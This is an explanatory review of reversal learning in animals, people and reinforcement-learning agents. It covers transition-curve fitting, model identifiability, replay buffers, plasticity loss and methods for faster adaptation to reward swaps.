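Regret also depends on both how long an agent takes to switch and how much reward it loses per error. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points (2026)* notes that a smaller difference between options adds less regret per trial but takes longer to detect. For example, the inferring agent with a hazard rate of 0.05 switched after two, three or six losses in a row with 80/20, 70/30 or 60/40 rewards. Each error lowers the expected reward by 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, so the regret from an unbroken run of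 losses is 1.2 in all three cases, even though the agent takes three times as long to switch with 60/40 rewards as with 80/20.

Computer scientists can sometimes break regret into parts. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments (2026)* separates the regret due to forced exploration, to the delay before the algorithm detects a change, and to learning after the detection. This separation is possible because the algorithm has an explicit detector, so its programmers know when it has registered a change. With an animal, researchers have to estimate that moment from its choices, for example by fitting a transition curve.

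Total reward is the simplest score and the least informative about the switch. Luck adds noise to it. With 80/20 rewards, the total over 20 trials has a standard deviation of about 1.8 rewards, even if the agent's choices are fixed. Long blocks also dilute the effect of a slow switch. If A persisted for 12 trials instead of 6, its share of rewarded trials would fall from 70% to 40% in a block of 20, but only from 96% to 92% in a block of 150.

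This effect can be large in practice, as it was for Lebedeva and colleagues' mice. With 80/20 rewards and most blocks lasting 125 to 175 trials, the mice earned a reward on 62% of trials, compared with 77% for an ideal observer. They took 11.3 trials after a swap to reach 50% correct, while the ideal observer took 2.2. But they also levelled off at 75% correct, compared with 97% for the ideal observer.

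By a rough calculation, the mice lost more reward to errors they kept making long after the swap than to slow switching. Suppose accuracy starts at 25% after a swap and jumps to 75% once the mouse switches. In a block of 150 trials, switching after 2.2 trials instead of 11.3 would raise the reward rate by only about two percentage points, a small part of the 15-point gap. A fivefold improvement in switching speed would therefore barely change total reward.

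## How can flexible switching be told apart from slow relearning?

A gradual rise in accuracy after a reversal suggests slow relearning, and a sudden one suggests flexible switching. But how researchers combine their data can make either pattern look like the other. Even when they measure the change in accuracy correctly, value updating and hidden-state inference may predict the same choices, so researchers also need experiments where the predictions differ.

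### Averages can hide abrupt switches

Suppose 20 agents go through the same 100/0 reversal. Each keeps choosing the old option until it switches permanently to the new one, the first agent on trial 1, the second on trial 2, and so on up to trial 20. Every agent goes from 0% to 100% correct in a single trial, but the group average rises gradually, from 5% on trial 1 to 50% on trial 10 and 100% on trial 20.

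When agents switch abruptly but on different trials, their average can look exactly like gradual value updating. If 10% of the agents that haven't yet switched do so on each trial, 10% have switched after one trial, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. A value that starts at 0 and moves towards 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 0.10, 0.65 and 0.88 after the same numbers of trials. Averaging one agent's choices over many reversals causes the same problem if the agent switches early on some and late on others.

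*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* notes that the psychologist W. K. Estes warned early on that an average curve could come from infinitely many sets of individual curves. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that averaging had misled research on conditioning. They found that responses in individual animals often appeared more abruptly than gradual learning would predict.

Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, followed their advice to fit a curve to each animal, but got a different answer. His rats learned that a 30-second sound or light ended with a food pellet. In the 22 rats he analysed, responding took an average of 129 trials to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level, with a range of 7 to 357. Some rats changed quickly, but the typical rat did not. The rats were learning the link between signal and food for the first time, so the result doesn't show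 how they would have responded to a reversal.

### Lining up the switches can create them

Lining up each animal's record at the trial where its behaviour changed most, and then averaging the records, can make gradual learning look abrupt. When Harris did this, his rats' responding jumped sharply at the change point. He found the same jump when he applied the procedure to simulated rats that learned gradually, with random variation from trial to trial.

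The procedure searches for large differences between neighbouring trials, some of which are due to chance. An extreme case is an agent that chooses by coin flip on every trial. If a researcher aligns its records at the first correct choice, accuracy is 0% before that trial, 100% on it and 50% afterwards.

Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, recommend lining up learning curves at the point where each animal reaches a criterion. This can help researchers find brain activity that animals share at the same stage of learning. But the aligned curves are poor evidence that the learning was sudden, unless curves from simulated gradual learners look different when aligned the same way.

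### Fitting a transition curve

A safer approach is to fit a curve to the choices, counting trials from the actual swap. Le and colleagues use an S-shaped curve with three parameters:

P(correct on trial t) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / [1 + exp(−k(t − s))]

The offset s is the trial on which accuracy passes 50%. The slope k sets how sharply accuracy rises. Accuracy takes about 4.4/k trials to go from 10% to 90% of its total rise. The lapse rate ε is the error rate that remains after the switch. The formula assumes that the agent strays from its preferred option equally often before and after switching.

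Agent A from the previous section pressed the old lever on trials 1 to 6 and never again, so its curve has an offset between trials 6 and 7, a very steep slope and no lapses. Agent B pressed the old lever on trials 1, 3, 6, 9, 13 and 16, and different curves can make its choices over the first 20 trials almost equally probable. One has no lapses and rises slowly from 46% correct on trial 1 to 88% on trial 20. Another jumps from 25% to 75% correct after trial 1 and stays there, with a lapse rate of 25%. We can't tell from this one reversal whether B relearned slowly or switched at once and then kept making mistakes.

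More reversals would help only if B behaved the same way each time. Otherwise, fitting one curve to all the reversals would bring back the averaging problem.

### Mice that change their behaviour between blocks

Le and colleagues designed their analysis for this situation. Their 21 mice did the 100/0 wheel task for up to 30 sessions. By the end, they made an average of 1.9 errors before their first correct choice in a block and were right on 79% of the last ten trials. A mouse that followed win-stay/lose-shift perfectly would make one error and be right on all of the last ten trials. The mice were therefore a little slow to switch, and after switching they sometimes returned to the unrewarded choice.

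To check whether one curve could describe a mouse's behavior, the researchers fitted a curve to each mouse's last five sessions and simulated a mouse that followed it in every block. In 20 of the 21 mice, accuracy varied more from block to block than in the simulations.

The researchers therefore fitted a hidden Markov model to sort the blocks into a few types. The model assumes that in each block the mouse is in one of several modes, each with its own offset, slope and lapse rate, and that the current mode affects which mode is likely to come next. The hidden state is the mouse's way of behaving, not the contingency. To choose the number of modes, the researchers fitted the model to 80% of the blocks and checked how well it predicted the other 20%. In a test on a simulated agent with three modes, the method recovered all three and matched most blocks to the correct mode.

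The real mice had two to six modes. In low-performance modes, below 65% correct, the curve was nearly flat. In intermediate modes, the mouse either switched late and then made few errors, or switched early and made many. In high-performance modes, above 84%, it switched early and made few errors. Seventeen of the 21 mice used modes from all three levels, and the other four used only low- and high-performance modes.

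Some of this mixture may reflect improvement over training, because the researchers fitted each mouse's whole training record at once. A mouse that performed poorly in its first week and well in its last would also have several modes. The comparison based on the last five sessions is better evidence that trained mice still varied.

### Can the curve identify the type of agent?

To find out what kind of agent would produce each curve, Le and colleagues next simulated 500 agents that updated values and 150 that inferred a hidden state, each with different settings. They grouped the agents by offset, slope, lapse rate and overall accuracy, which gave four groups of value learners and two groups of inferring agents. They then trained a classifier to identify an agent's group from its curve. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance.

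That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had formed the groups from the same four measurements that they gave the classifier, so the groups were bound to be fairly easy to separate. In the simulation, a low lapse rate also strongly suggested that an agent was inferring, but only because the researchers had built random choices into the value learners and not into the inferring agents. An inferring animal that occasionally tried the other side would have a high lapse rate and could be grouped with the value learners.

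The mice may be such animals. Mriganka Sur, one of the researchers, told the Picower Institute that mice can form an inference-based model of the task but don't persist with it. Even when one side always gives a reward, they sometimes try the other. The classifier assigned 9% of blocks to inference modes in the first five days and 22% on day 30. If some of the mice's lapses were deliberate checks, the true share could be higher.

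Moore and Kuchibhotla describe an experiment that also separates what mice know from what they do. Mice learned to lick after one tone, which brought water, and to hold back after another. Early in training, they told the tones apart better on occasional trials when no water was available than on ordinary trials. This method is harder to use in a reversal test, because a missing reward is itself a sign that the contingency has changed.

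The curve is also ambiguous when an inferring agent assumes that swaps are rare. Le and colleagues found that such agents switch late, as do value learners with a low learning rate and few random choices. For example, an inferring agent that assumes 80/20 rewards and a hazard rate of 0.001 leaves its old option after five losses in a row. A value learner that has a learning rate of 0.4 and always picks the higher-valued option can also switch after five losses. If it values the old option at 1 and the new one at 0.1, five losses lower the old value to 0.08. On a 100/0 task, both agents make five errors and then none, so a steep curve doesn't prove that an agent inferred the swap.

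### When two models make the same choices

Analyzing individual choices instead of curves doesn't always distinguish flexible switching from slow relearning. In 2022, Celia Beron and colleagues reported that a value-based model and a "sticky" Bayesian model could describe mouse choices about equally well. The sticky model combines inference about the hidden state with a tendency to repeat the last choice. Researchers call this an identifiability problem because they can't tell from the data which model produced them.

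The problem is worst when the value model updates both options. The model that best fitted monkeys' choices in *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* did this. After a large reward, it moved the value of the unchosen option in the opposite direction. Suppose a similar agent scores a reward as 1 and a loss as −1, and treats the unchosen lever as if it had given the opposite result. Its learning rate is 0.33, and it always picks the lever with the higher value. The table compares it with the inferring agent described earlier, which assumes 80/20 rewards and a hazard rate of 0.05. Both start out convinced that the left lever is better. The value learner's two lever values are always exact opposites, so it prefers the right lever whenever that lever's value is above zero.

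| Outcomes so far | Belief that right is better | Value of right lever | Next choice of both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on left | 0.17 | −0.34 | Left |
| Two losses on left | 0.51 | 0.10 | Right |
| Loss, reward, loss on left | 0.32 | −0.04 | Left |
| Two losses on left, loss on right | 0.21 | −0.26 | Left |
| Two losses on left, then reward and loss on right | 0.46 | −0.06 | Left |
| Two losses on left, then two rewards and a loss on right | 0.67 | 0.07 | Right |

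The agents agree in every row. The inferring agent keeps a probability and the value learner keeps values, but both gradually discount old outcomes as they add new ones. Changing how noisy the rewards are could tell them apart. If the reward probabilities became 60/40 and the inferring agent learned this, it would take about six losses in a row to leave an option it was sure of. The value learner, with its learning rate fixed, would leave after two at most.

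In some studies, one model clearly fits best. *Older adults fail to form stable task representations during model-based reversal inference* compared a hidden-state model of people's choices with three value-updating models and a rule that used only the last outcome. One of the value-updating models updated linked values together, and another had a learning rate that changed with surprise. Both features can speed up a reversal, but the hidden-state model still fit best.

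Brain recordings may help tell inference from relearning when both would produce the same choices. Suppose an inferring agent and a basic value learner both try the newly rewarded option on the same trial after a swap on a 100/0 task. The inferring agent predicts a reward, while the value learner doesn't. Many researchers think that dopamine neurons signal the difference between received and predicted reward, which would be larger for the value learner. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* applies this approach to a serial reversal task and, as its title states, favours inference. However, a value learner that updates both options after each outcome would also predict the reward, so researchers need to include that model in the comparison.

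### Predicting new choices and simulating whole sessions

A model with more parameters can nearly always fit the same data more closely, partly by fitting noise. Researchers therefore use held-out prediction, fitting each model to some of an animal's choices and testing how well it predicts the rest.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this check on models written by AI. The researchers ask a language model to write a short Python function that predicts people's choices among three options, with a swap every 15 trials. They score the function on each half of a participant's 90 trials and penalize extra parameters. They also test that it doesn't use a choice or an outcome before it has happened. But the prompt reveals the schedule, so a function could in principle reset its values every 15 trials. It might then predict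 the held-out half well even if the participants never learned the schedule, because the swaps in that half are equally regular.

A model that doesn't learn at all can also predict an animal's choices well. If the animal switches once in a block of 20 trials, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right about 95% of the time. The model receives the animal's real last choice as an input, so its predictions are correct again one trial after each switch.

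Simulation exposes this weakness. The fitted model makes its own choices and receives its own rewards for a whole session, and the model that only repeats its last choice would never reverse. *How uncertain are you* simulated models fitted to people's choices in this way. Both a Bayesian model and a Rescorla–Wagner model reproduced the drop in accuracy after a swap and the recovery on the next trial, while a model without reversals did not do so consistently. The simulations therefore counted against the model without reversals but did not distinguish between the other two.

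Researchers can test beforehand whether their model comparison can tell flexible switching from slow relearning. They simulate choices from each model, fit all the models to each simulated dataset, and check whether the model that produced the data scores best. If it often doesn't, a narrow lead for one model on real data is weak evidence for that model.

### Tiny recurrent networks

Comparing models only shows which of the candidates is best, and all of them may be wrong. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead used a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one trial to the next, to find the update rule. The network had as few as one to four units, each holding a number that changed after every trial. It received the animal's last choice and its outcome, and learned to predict the next choice.

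For reversal learning, the researchers used 15,500 trials from two macaques and 67,009 from ten mice. The networks predicted held-out choices better than more than 30 existing models, including ideal observers. Networks with two units were enough for the macaques. Even a network this small has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the usual models, so testing on held-out choices was essential. When the researchers simulated agents with known rules, the networks predicted the agents' choices as well as the true model did.

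A one-unit network represents the strength of the animal's preference as a single number, so Ji-An and colleagues could plot how each outcome changed it. In a Bayesian model, a missed reward on one option has the same effect as a reward on the other, so it can push the preference past the point of indifference. In a basic value model, missed rewards only push the preference towards that point. The network fitted to one of the macaques showed the second pattern, so they conclude that the monkey's behaviour was closer to value learning.

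Unlike the standard models, the two-unit network moved the value of the chosen option towards the value of the other option after a missed reward, instead of towards zero. If the old option is worth 0.8 and the new one 0.2, missed rewards can bring the old value close to 0.2 but never below it. When the researchers added this rule to an ordinary value model, the model predicted choices nearly as well as the network did.

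This is surprising, because the data come from the same project in which Bartolo and Averbeck found rapid switches and Kim and colleagues found brain activity that followed the probability of a reversal. The results may be compatible. In the fitted network, an unexpected reward strongly changes the preference. A monkey could lose its preference after a few missed rewards, try the other option, get a reward and switch quickly, without concluding that the options had swapped. Its brain could also carry information about the swap that it did not fully use when choosing.

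Results from other flexible models also suggest something between the two families. In *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning*, the model that best predicted human and primate choices updated values, but in a way that depended on context. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) uses a stricter test, predicting the behavior of mice left out of training. Its networks did better than standard learning rules, although the task was a sensory decision, not a reversal.

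The main drawback is the amount of data the networks need. Ji-An and colleagues' networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal before they did better than the simpler models. The researchers reduced this to 350 in one task by training a large network on many animals and then training a small one to imitate it for each individual. Even that is far more trials than most grackles would need for acquisition and one reversal.

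### Experiments that separate the explanations

A better experiment can often distinguish flexible switching from slow relearning more clearly than a better model can. One useful control is a naive learner, which learns the new contingency without having learned the old one. If it takes about as long as the reversing agent, the old preference probably isn't slowing the reversal.

In Lukas and colleagues' model, the average untrained grackle, with a learning rate of 0.03, takes about 67 trials to reach 85% correct after a swap. It would take about 27 if it started out valuing both tubes equally, at 0.1. The other 40 trials are needed because it learned the opposite first. Earlier learning always slows a basic value learner with fixed settings in this way, so an agent that reverses faster than a comparable naive learner must be doing something other than basic value learning.

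A truly naive animal also lacks practice with the equipment, which could itself slow its learning. A fairer comparison is an equally experienced animal learning a new pair of options. With artificial agents, researchers can start an identical program from scratch, though a program that keeps training on a store of old experience (a replay buffer) needs a further control.

Improvement over serial reversals also rules out a learner with fixed settings, but either a rising learning rate or a growing expectation of swaps could explain it. On a 100/0 task, however, even a basic value learner with a learning rate of 1 would be undecided after its first missed reward and would switch at most half the time. The people in Sang and colleagues' study nearly always switched, so they must have been using more than basic value learning. The macaques' switching rate of 71% is harder to interpret because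 it includes stray choices later in the block, after which even a basic value learner would go back to the better option. Counting only the first missed reward after each swap would avoid this problem.

An agent can pass this test by following win-stay/lose-shift, so a stronger version uses more than two options. Suppose A is worth 0.8, C is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.2, and the experimenter repeatedly swaps the rewards of A and B. When A's reward drops, a basic value learner should turn to C, its second-best option. An agent that has learned how the swaps work should go straight to B, even though it hasn't tried B since the change.

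The task in *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* can help tell switching from relearning because the values of its five pictures reverse together. Suppose a monkey has learned that the first to fifth pictures are worth 1 to 5, and then the fifth brings a reward of only 1. If the next choice is between the second and fourth pictures, a model that learns only from experience would still choose the fourth. A model that infers the reversal would choose the second, which is now worth 4. A higher learning rate can't produce this choice, because the monkey hasn't chosen either picture since the reversal. A value-learning model that links the pictures could, so choosing the second picture shows that the agent knows how the rewards are related, but not that it calculates probabilities.

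Finally, the timing of the swap should be hard to predict, because animals can learn a fixed schedule, as pigeons do in the midsession task. Random block lengths reduce this problem but may not remove it. In Le and colleagues' task, if the mouse was accurate enough for a swap, the chance of one rose from 1 in 11 at the earliest point to certainty at the latest. One of the rat experiments that Ji-An and colleagues analysed used a less predictable schedule. After at least ten trials, the chance of a swap was 2% on every trial, so a swap did not become more likely the longer the rat waited.

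Researchers can also look for anticipation in the animals' choices. Le and colleagues repeated their analysis, including the three trials before each swap, and found some high-performance modes in which mice switched before the swap. The share of such blocks was low and stayed about the same throughout training. That share should have grown if the mice were learning when to expect the swap, so occasional exploration is at least as good an explanation. Leaving out an expected swap would be a more direct test, because an animal relying on timing would abandon an option that was still giving rewards.

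## How do agents that learn by changing their weights respond to a reversal?

Some reinforcement-learning programs store what they have learned in a table of values, and others in the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Either kind can adapt to a reversal only by changing its stored values or weights. The time this takes often depends less on how fast the program learns than on how soon it tries the option that has become better.

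### Waiting for a lucky choice

The simplest standard agent is a Q-learner that picks the option with the higher value on 90% of trials and a random option on the other 10%. Suppose it has learned from a 100/0 task that the left lever is worth 1 and the right lever 0, and the experimenter then swaps the rewards. Each unrewarded press lowers the left lever's value by a fixed proportion, so the value approaches 0 but never falls below it. The right lever's value stays at 0 until the agent presses that lever. The agent therefore keeps preferring the left lever until a random choice lands on the right one. This has a 5% chance on each trial, so it takes 20 trials on average, but in about one reversal in 20 it takes more than 58.

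A higher learning rate speeds up the switch only up to a point. With α at 0.1, the agent starts to prefer the right lever after about 28 trials on average, because a single reward often isn't enough to raise that lever's value above the other's. With α at 0.5, one reward is nearly always enough, and the average falls to about 20 trials, which is the lowest that any learning rate below 1 can achieve.

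The softmax rule in the grackle model avoids this problem because its choices depend on the size of the difference between the values. As the old option's value falls, a softmax agent tries the new option more often, whereas the Q-learner tries it equally rarely whether the values are 1 and 0 or 0.001 and 0.

With α at 0.5, the Q-learner also produces misleading data. It presses the left lever on 95% of trials, finds the reward on the right lever by chance, and from then on presses the right lever on 95% of trials. A transition curve fitted to that reversal would be very steep, although the agent did not infer that the rewards had swapped. The sign that it did not is the long and irregular delay before it switches, whereas people whom Sang and colleagues tested on a 100/0 task typically switched after a single error.

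More exploration shortens the wait but reduces reward the rest of the time. If the agent chose at random on 20% of trials, it would find the new option after 10 trials on average, but it would also pick the wrong lever on 10% of trials between swaps instead of 5%.

### What neural networks add

A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates values with a neural network instead of a table, so it can handle inputs such as game screen images. All its estimates depend on the same weights, so an update that lowers one value can shift many others. Learning a new contingency may therefore damage skills unrelated to the change, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

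A DQN also stores its experiences in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them, which lets it use each experience many times. After a reversal, the buffer is full of outdated rewards. Suppose the Q-learner above kept its last 1,000 trials and its values settled at the average stored reward for each lever. After 100 trials under the new contingency, only a tenth of the buffer would be up to date, and the averages would be 0.9 for the left lever and 0.1 for the right. They would meet only after about 500 trials, compared with 20 to 30 without the buffer.

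Agents often explore less as training goes on. A typical DQN starts by choosing entirely at random and gradually reduces the share of random choices to a few per cent. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another widely used algorithm, usually has no fixed share of random choices. It adjusts the probability of each action directly, raising it when the action turns out better than expected. After long success, the alternatives can become extremely unlikely. An agent that presses the other lever 0.1% of the time would need 1,000 trials on average to find the reward there if that rate stayed fixed. Missed rewards raise the rate, but the correction shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. With softmax probabilities, a missed reward shifts the preference one-fiftieth as much when the agent picks its favourite lever 99.9% of the time as when it picks it 95% of the time.

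### How a replay buffer can reverse a ranking

The buffer can matter more than the learning rule being tested. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) compared a DQN with Disco103, a learning rule that was discovered by computer search and outperformed PPO on standard benchmarks. The agents played Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a ball. After 87,000 moves, either the controls swapped, so that each action had the opposite effect, or the reward moved. The agents then had another 87,000 moves to adapt. Luo repeated each condition 18 times.

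Luo tested three versions of the DQN. The first had its usual buffer of 100,000 experiences. The second had a buffer of 28,672, the same capacity as Disco103's. The third had the large buffer, but Luo emptied it when the change happened. The table gives the average score over all moves after the change, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, and the number of runs that reached a score of 0.8.

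| Agent | Controls swapped: average score | Runs reaching 0.8 | Reward moved: average score | Runs reaching 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 0.56 | 18 of 18 | 0.52 | 18 of 18 |
| DQN, large buffer | 0.05 | 1 of 18 | 0.05 | 0 of 18 |
| DQN, matched buffer | 0.66 | 18 of 18 | 0.45 | 11 of 18 |
| DQN, emptied buffer | 0.88 | 18 of 18 | 0.62 | 14 of 18 |

When the controls swapped, Disco103 seemed to recover far better than the ordinary DQN, leading by 0.516 in the area under the recovery curve. But it trailed by 0.090 with matched buffers and by 0.315 with an emptied buffer. The large buffer could hold everything the DQN had done before the change, and more than half of its contents were out of date for the next 50,000 moves. The smaller buffer had replaced all its old contents after about 29,000 moves.

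The matched comparison is fairer but still does not isolate the effect of the learning rule, because the two systems also differ in how often they train and how they sample their buffers. Emptying the buffer is useful for diagnosis, but it requires knowing when the rewards changed, and an agent in an unannounced reversal does not know this.

When the reward moved, Disco103 still led the DQN by 0.070 with matched buffers. It fell behind, by 0.090, only when Luo emptied the DQN's buffer. Even then, the DQN was ahead on average over the whole period but not at the end, when it scored about 0.79 and Disco103 scored 1.00. Four of the 18 DQN runs with an emptied buffer never reached 0.8.

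Swapping what the levers do is equivalent to swapping their rewards in a two-lever test, but the two changes pose different problems in a game like Catch. If the controls are swapped, the same positions still earn reward, but the agent must learn new actions to reach them. Moving the reward leaves the effects of the actions unchanged, but the agent must learn to reach different positions.

Luo tested two further changes in the same game, mirroring the picture that the agent saw and, separately, reversing the sign of the reward. Disco103 averaged 0.63 after the picture was mirrored, against 0.24 for A2C, an algorithm related to PPO, but A2C did better with the reversed reward, at 0.90 against 0.71. A ranking of agents on one kind of reversal may therefore not hold for another. The reversed reward may be easy to adapt to because missing the ball takes no skill. A random player misses about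 seven times in eight, so an agent that departs from its old play will soon find that misses are now rewarded.

It also helps to run the same agents without a reversal, to estimate how well they would otherwise have scored. In the game Breakout, Disco103 scored 9.8 before its controls were swapped and 8.8 at the end, while A2C went from 5.0 to 5.2. Without the swap, Disco103 reached 12.3 and A2C reached 5.7. By that standard, neither had fully caught up, although A2C had passed its earlier score. Disco103 had lost much more.

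### Relearning a game after an update

In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called SpireZero on *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies. SpireZero learns by PPO from its own play and wins 73% of games at the highest difficulty. The game's developers regularly release updates that change the rules of some cards, so the researchers could study changes that nobody had designed as an experiment. They could replay the same games before and after an update, and could undo any single change to measure its effect.

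The first update changed 57 cards and many other rules. The win rate of the agent playing one character, the Ironclad, fell by 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the loss came from a single card, Forgotten Ritual, which had always given the player energy but now did so only if the player had already removed another card from the fight that turn. Restoring the card's old rule brought back all 10 points. With the new rule in place, further training recovered the lost win rate in three to five hours, using about 3% of the experience needed to learn from scratch. The agent still played the old version of the game as well as an agent that had never switched to the new one, so it had not forgotten its other skills.

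The second update rebalanced 40 cards for another character, the Fool, and the agent's win rate with that character fell from 55% to 21%. No single card accounted for more than a few points of the drop. After 300 million further decisions, the agent had regained 10 of the 34 lost points, no faster than it had first learned the character. It still almost never took eight of the 12 cards that the update had strengthened.

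The Ironclad agent's hours-long recovery after the first update consisted mostly of learning to avoid the weakened card, Forgotten Ritual. Before the update, the agent had taken the card at three out of four opportunities. Afterward, that rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. The researchers then restored the card's original rule, making this part of the study close to a true reversal and back again. They offered the adapted agent the restored card 156 times, and it never took it. Even with further training, the agent ignored the card for roughly 200 million decisions. It needed 400 to 500 million to return to about half its former rate, more than ten times as long as the rate had taken to halve.

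The difference follows from what the agent could observe. While it was taking the card in most games, it had plenty of evidence that the card had become worse. After it stopped, it had almost no evidence that the card had become better, and it began to recover only because the game occasionally put a copy in its hand during a fight. Outdated data cannot explain the delay, since SpireZero has no replay buffer and uses each batch of experience once.

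Wang and colleagues compare this to the hot-stove effect in human learning, in which people avoid something after a bad experience and so never find out that it has improved. It is the Q-learner's problem on a larger scale. In an ordinary reversal, the old option stops being rewarded, which gives the agent a reason to try something else. When the researchers restored the card, nothing the agent was already doing became less rewarding, so it had no such reason.

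*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) reports a similar asymmetry in a small maze with lava. When harmless lava became harmful, an agent called Dreamer, which trains partly in its own learned simulation of the world, adapted fully. When harmful lava became safe and opened a shortcut, Dreamer never found it. An agent that has learned to stay out of the lava has no way to discover that it is now safe. These results come from only three runs, but in a separate comparison of exploration methods, some found such a shortcut and others never did.

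### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. An agent with this problem may reverse slowly even if it tries the better option often. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed causes. Units in the network may become dormant and contribute almost nothing to its output. The network may lose useful properties of its starting weights, or the values it has to predict may change in size. Poorly chosen training settings may also be a cause. Researchers have not settled which of these matters most.

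SpireZero offers some evidence that the size of the learning steps matters. An early version trained with large steps had nearly half of its units dormant and was much worse than an untrained network at fitting new targets. Later versions, which changed their policy by about a twentieth of the usual amount at each step, had no dormant units in their main layers after billions of decisions. When the first update arrived, a network that had trained for 3.5 billion decisions adapted at least as fast as a fresh network that had copied its behaviour.

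The small steps also made recovery from the update faster, contrary to what the two-lever example would suggest. A high learning rate is useful in a 100/0 task because every outcome is reliable. In a long card game, a win or a loss is very weak evidence about any one of several hundred decisions. For a skilled agent, two batches of more than 100,000 decisions produced almost unrelated changes to the policy, so large steps mostly followed noise. One agent's win rate fell from 73% to between 5% and 11% when the researchers continued training it with step sizes typical for PPO.

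An agent's plasticity can also depend on whether its actions controlled its earlier rewards. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a game in which the model gives two answers in a row, each A or B. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Both then learned a similar game with new symbols, in which the rewarded sequence was the original one, its reverse or one of two others. Averaged over the four sequences, the copy that had controlled its rewards improved more in all eight pairs, by about four percentage points of the available reward.

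The copies had also practised different answers in the first game, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on its answers again learned the later task faster. Every copy had practised the reverse sequence in another game, so this was not a clean test of reversal. But the result suggests that two agents can learn at different speeds after a swap for reasons that can't be seen in their accuracy before it.

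Preserving plasticity is not enough to make an agent adapt quickly. Tang and colleagues studied agents in Forager, a simulated world of mushrooms to collect, whose rewards can change without warning. They found that methods for preserving plasticity helped somewhat, but giving the agent a memory of recent events helped more.

### Giving recent experience more weight

Some remedies aim to reduce the influence of outdated rewards. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply each new reward by a factor that grows slowly during training, typically by 2% every 100,000 steps. Rewards already in the replay buffer keep their old size, so recent ones have more influence. This raised a DQN's average score on 30 Atari games by 11.5% and another algorithm's combined score on eight simulated robot tasks by 18.5%.

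These benchmarks do not include reversals, and inflation's direct effect on a reversal should be small. In a buffer that covers a million steps, the newest rewards would be only 22% larger than the oldest. With such a buffer, the two-lever agent's stored averages would become equal after about 475,000 steps instead of 500,000. Lee and colleagues do report signs of faster adaptation when a simulated running robot's objective changed, but this may be because inflation also strengthens the learning signal late in training and leaves fewer units dormant.

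At a high inflation rate of 10%, the agents had the fewest dormant units but scored well below those trained without inflation. In a simple maze with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, high inflation also made agents more likely to settle for the small reward. Exploring for longer reduced this problem.

### Separating lasting from temporary values

Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, represent each value as the sum of two parts. The permanent part learns slowly from all the agent's experience. The transient part quickly learns to correct the permanent part's errors in the current situation, and the agent regularly shrinks the transient part or resets it to zero.

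In a serial reversal, each lever gives a reward about half the time in the long run, so the permanent values would settle near 0.5. While the left lever is the rewarded one, the transient part adds 0.5 to its value and subtracts 0.5 from the right lever's. After a swap, missed rewards lower the left lever's value. But as the transient part fades, the right lever's value also drifts back up towards 0.5, even though the agent has not pressed it. The agent will then try the right lever without first having to pick it at random.

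Anand and Precup tested the idea on a chain of seven positions with a reward at each end, where the sizes of the rewards changed every 50 episodes. Their agent readjusted within five episodes of each change. An ordinary Q-learner took longer, and one that erased everything it had learned at each change did worst. But Anand and Precup's agent had considerable help. It was given the timing of each change, and its transient part used a single input that the researchers had tied to the location of the reward.

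A harder test used photographs and did not tell the agent about the changes. The best action changed every 100,000 steps, and the new agent again recovered faster than a standard deep Q-learning method. Adding a technique that protects old knowledge, or one that renews little-used units, did not noticeably help the standard method. In a separate test with one change, the new agent adapted faster than networks that reset some or all of their weights at the moment of the change. Its advantage probably comes from storing the transient values in a table instead of a network, which lets it correct one value without disturbing many others.

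### Dropping old preferences and retrying neglected options

Chalmers and Luczak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, changed the value update by multiplying each prediction error by the probability with which the agent made that choice. For example, the agent applies 90% of the usual correction when an option it picks 90% of the time fails, but only 5% when an option it picks 5% of the time succeeds. It therefore quickly gives up a favourite option that starts failing, but needs several successes before it settles on a replacement.

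One experiment compared the new rule with ordinary Q-learning on a choice between seven options. Every 100 steps, the best option stopped giving rewards. Ordinary Q-learning collected more reward at first, but the new rule soon overtook it. The ordinary agent needed a very high learning rate to abandon the previously best option in time, and this sometimes made it commit to a mediocre option after one lucky reward. The new rule's caution became a disadvantage when there were many options, because the agent could spend too long comparing them before the next change.

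Algorithms for non-stationary bandits, which are choice problems whose reward probabilities change over time, deal with neglected options more directly. In one approach, the agent discounts old outcomes or forgets those older than a fixed number of trials. It also adds a bonus to the value of any option about which it has little recent information. The bonus grows while an option goes untried, until the agent chooses it again.

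Regular retries discover a swap sooner than equally frequent random ones. The Q-learner that explores on 10% of trials chooses the worse lever on 5% of all trials and takes 20 trials on average to discover a swap. An agent that retried the worse lever every 20 trials would choose it just as often, but would discover the swap after about 10 trials on average and always within 20.

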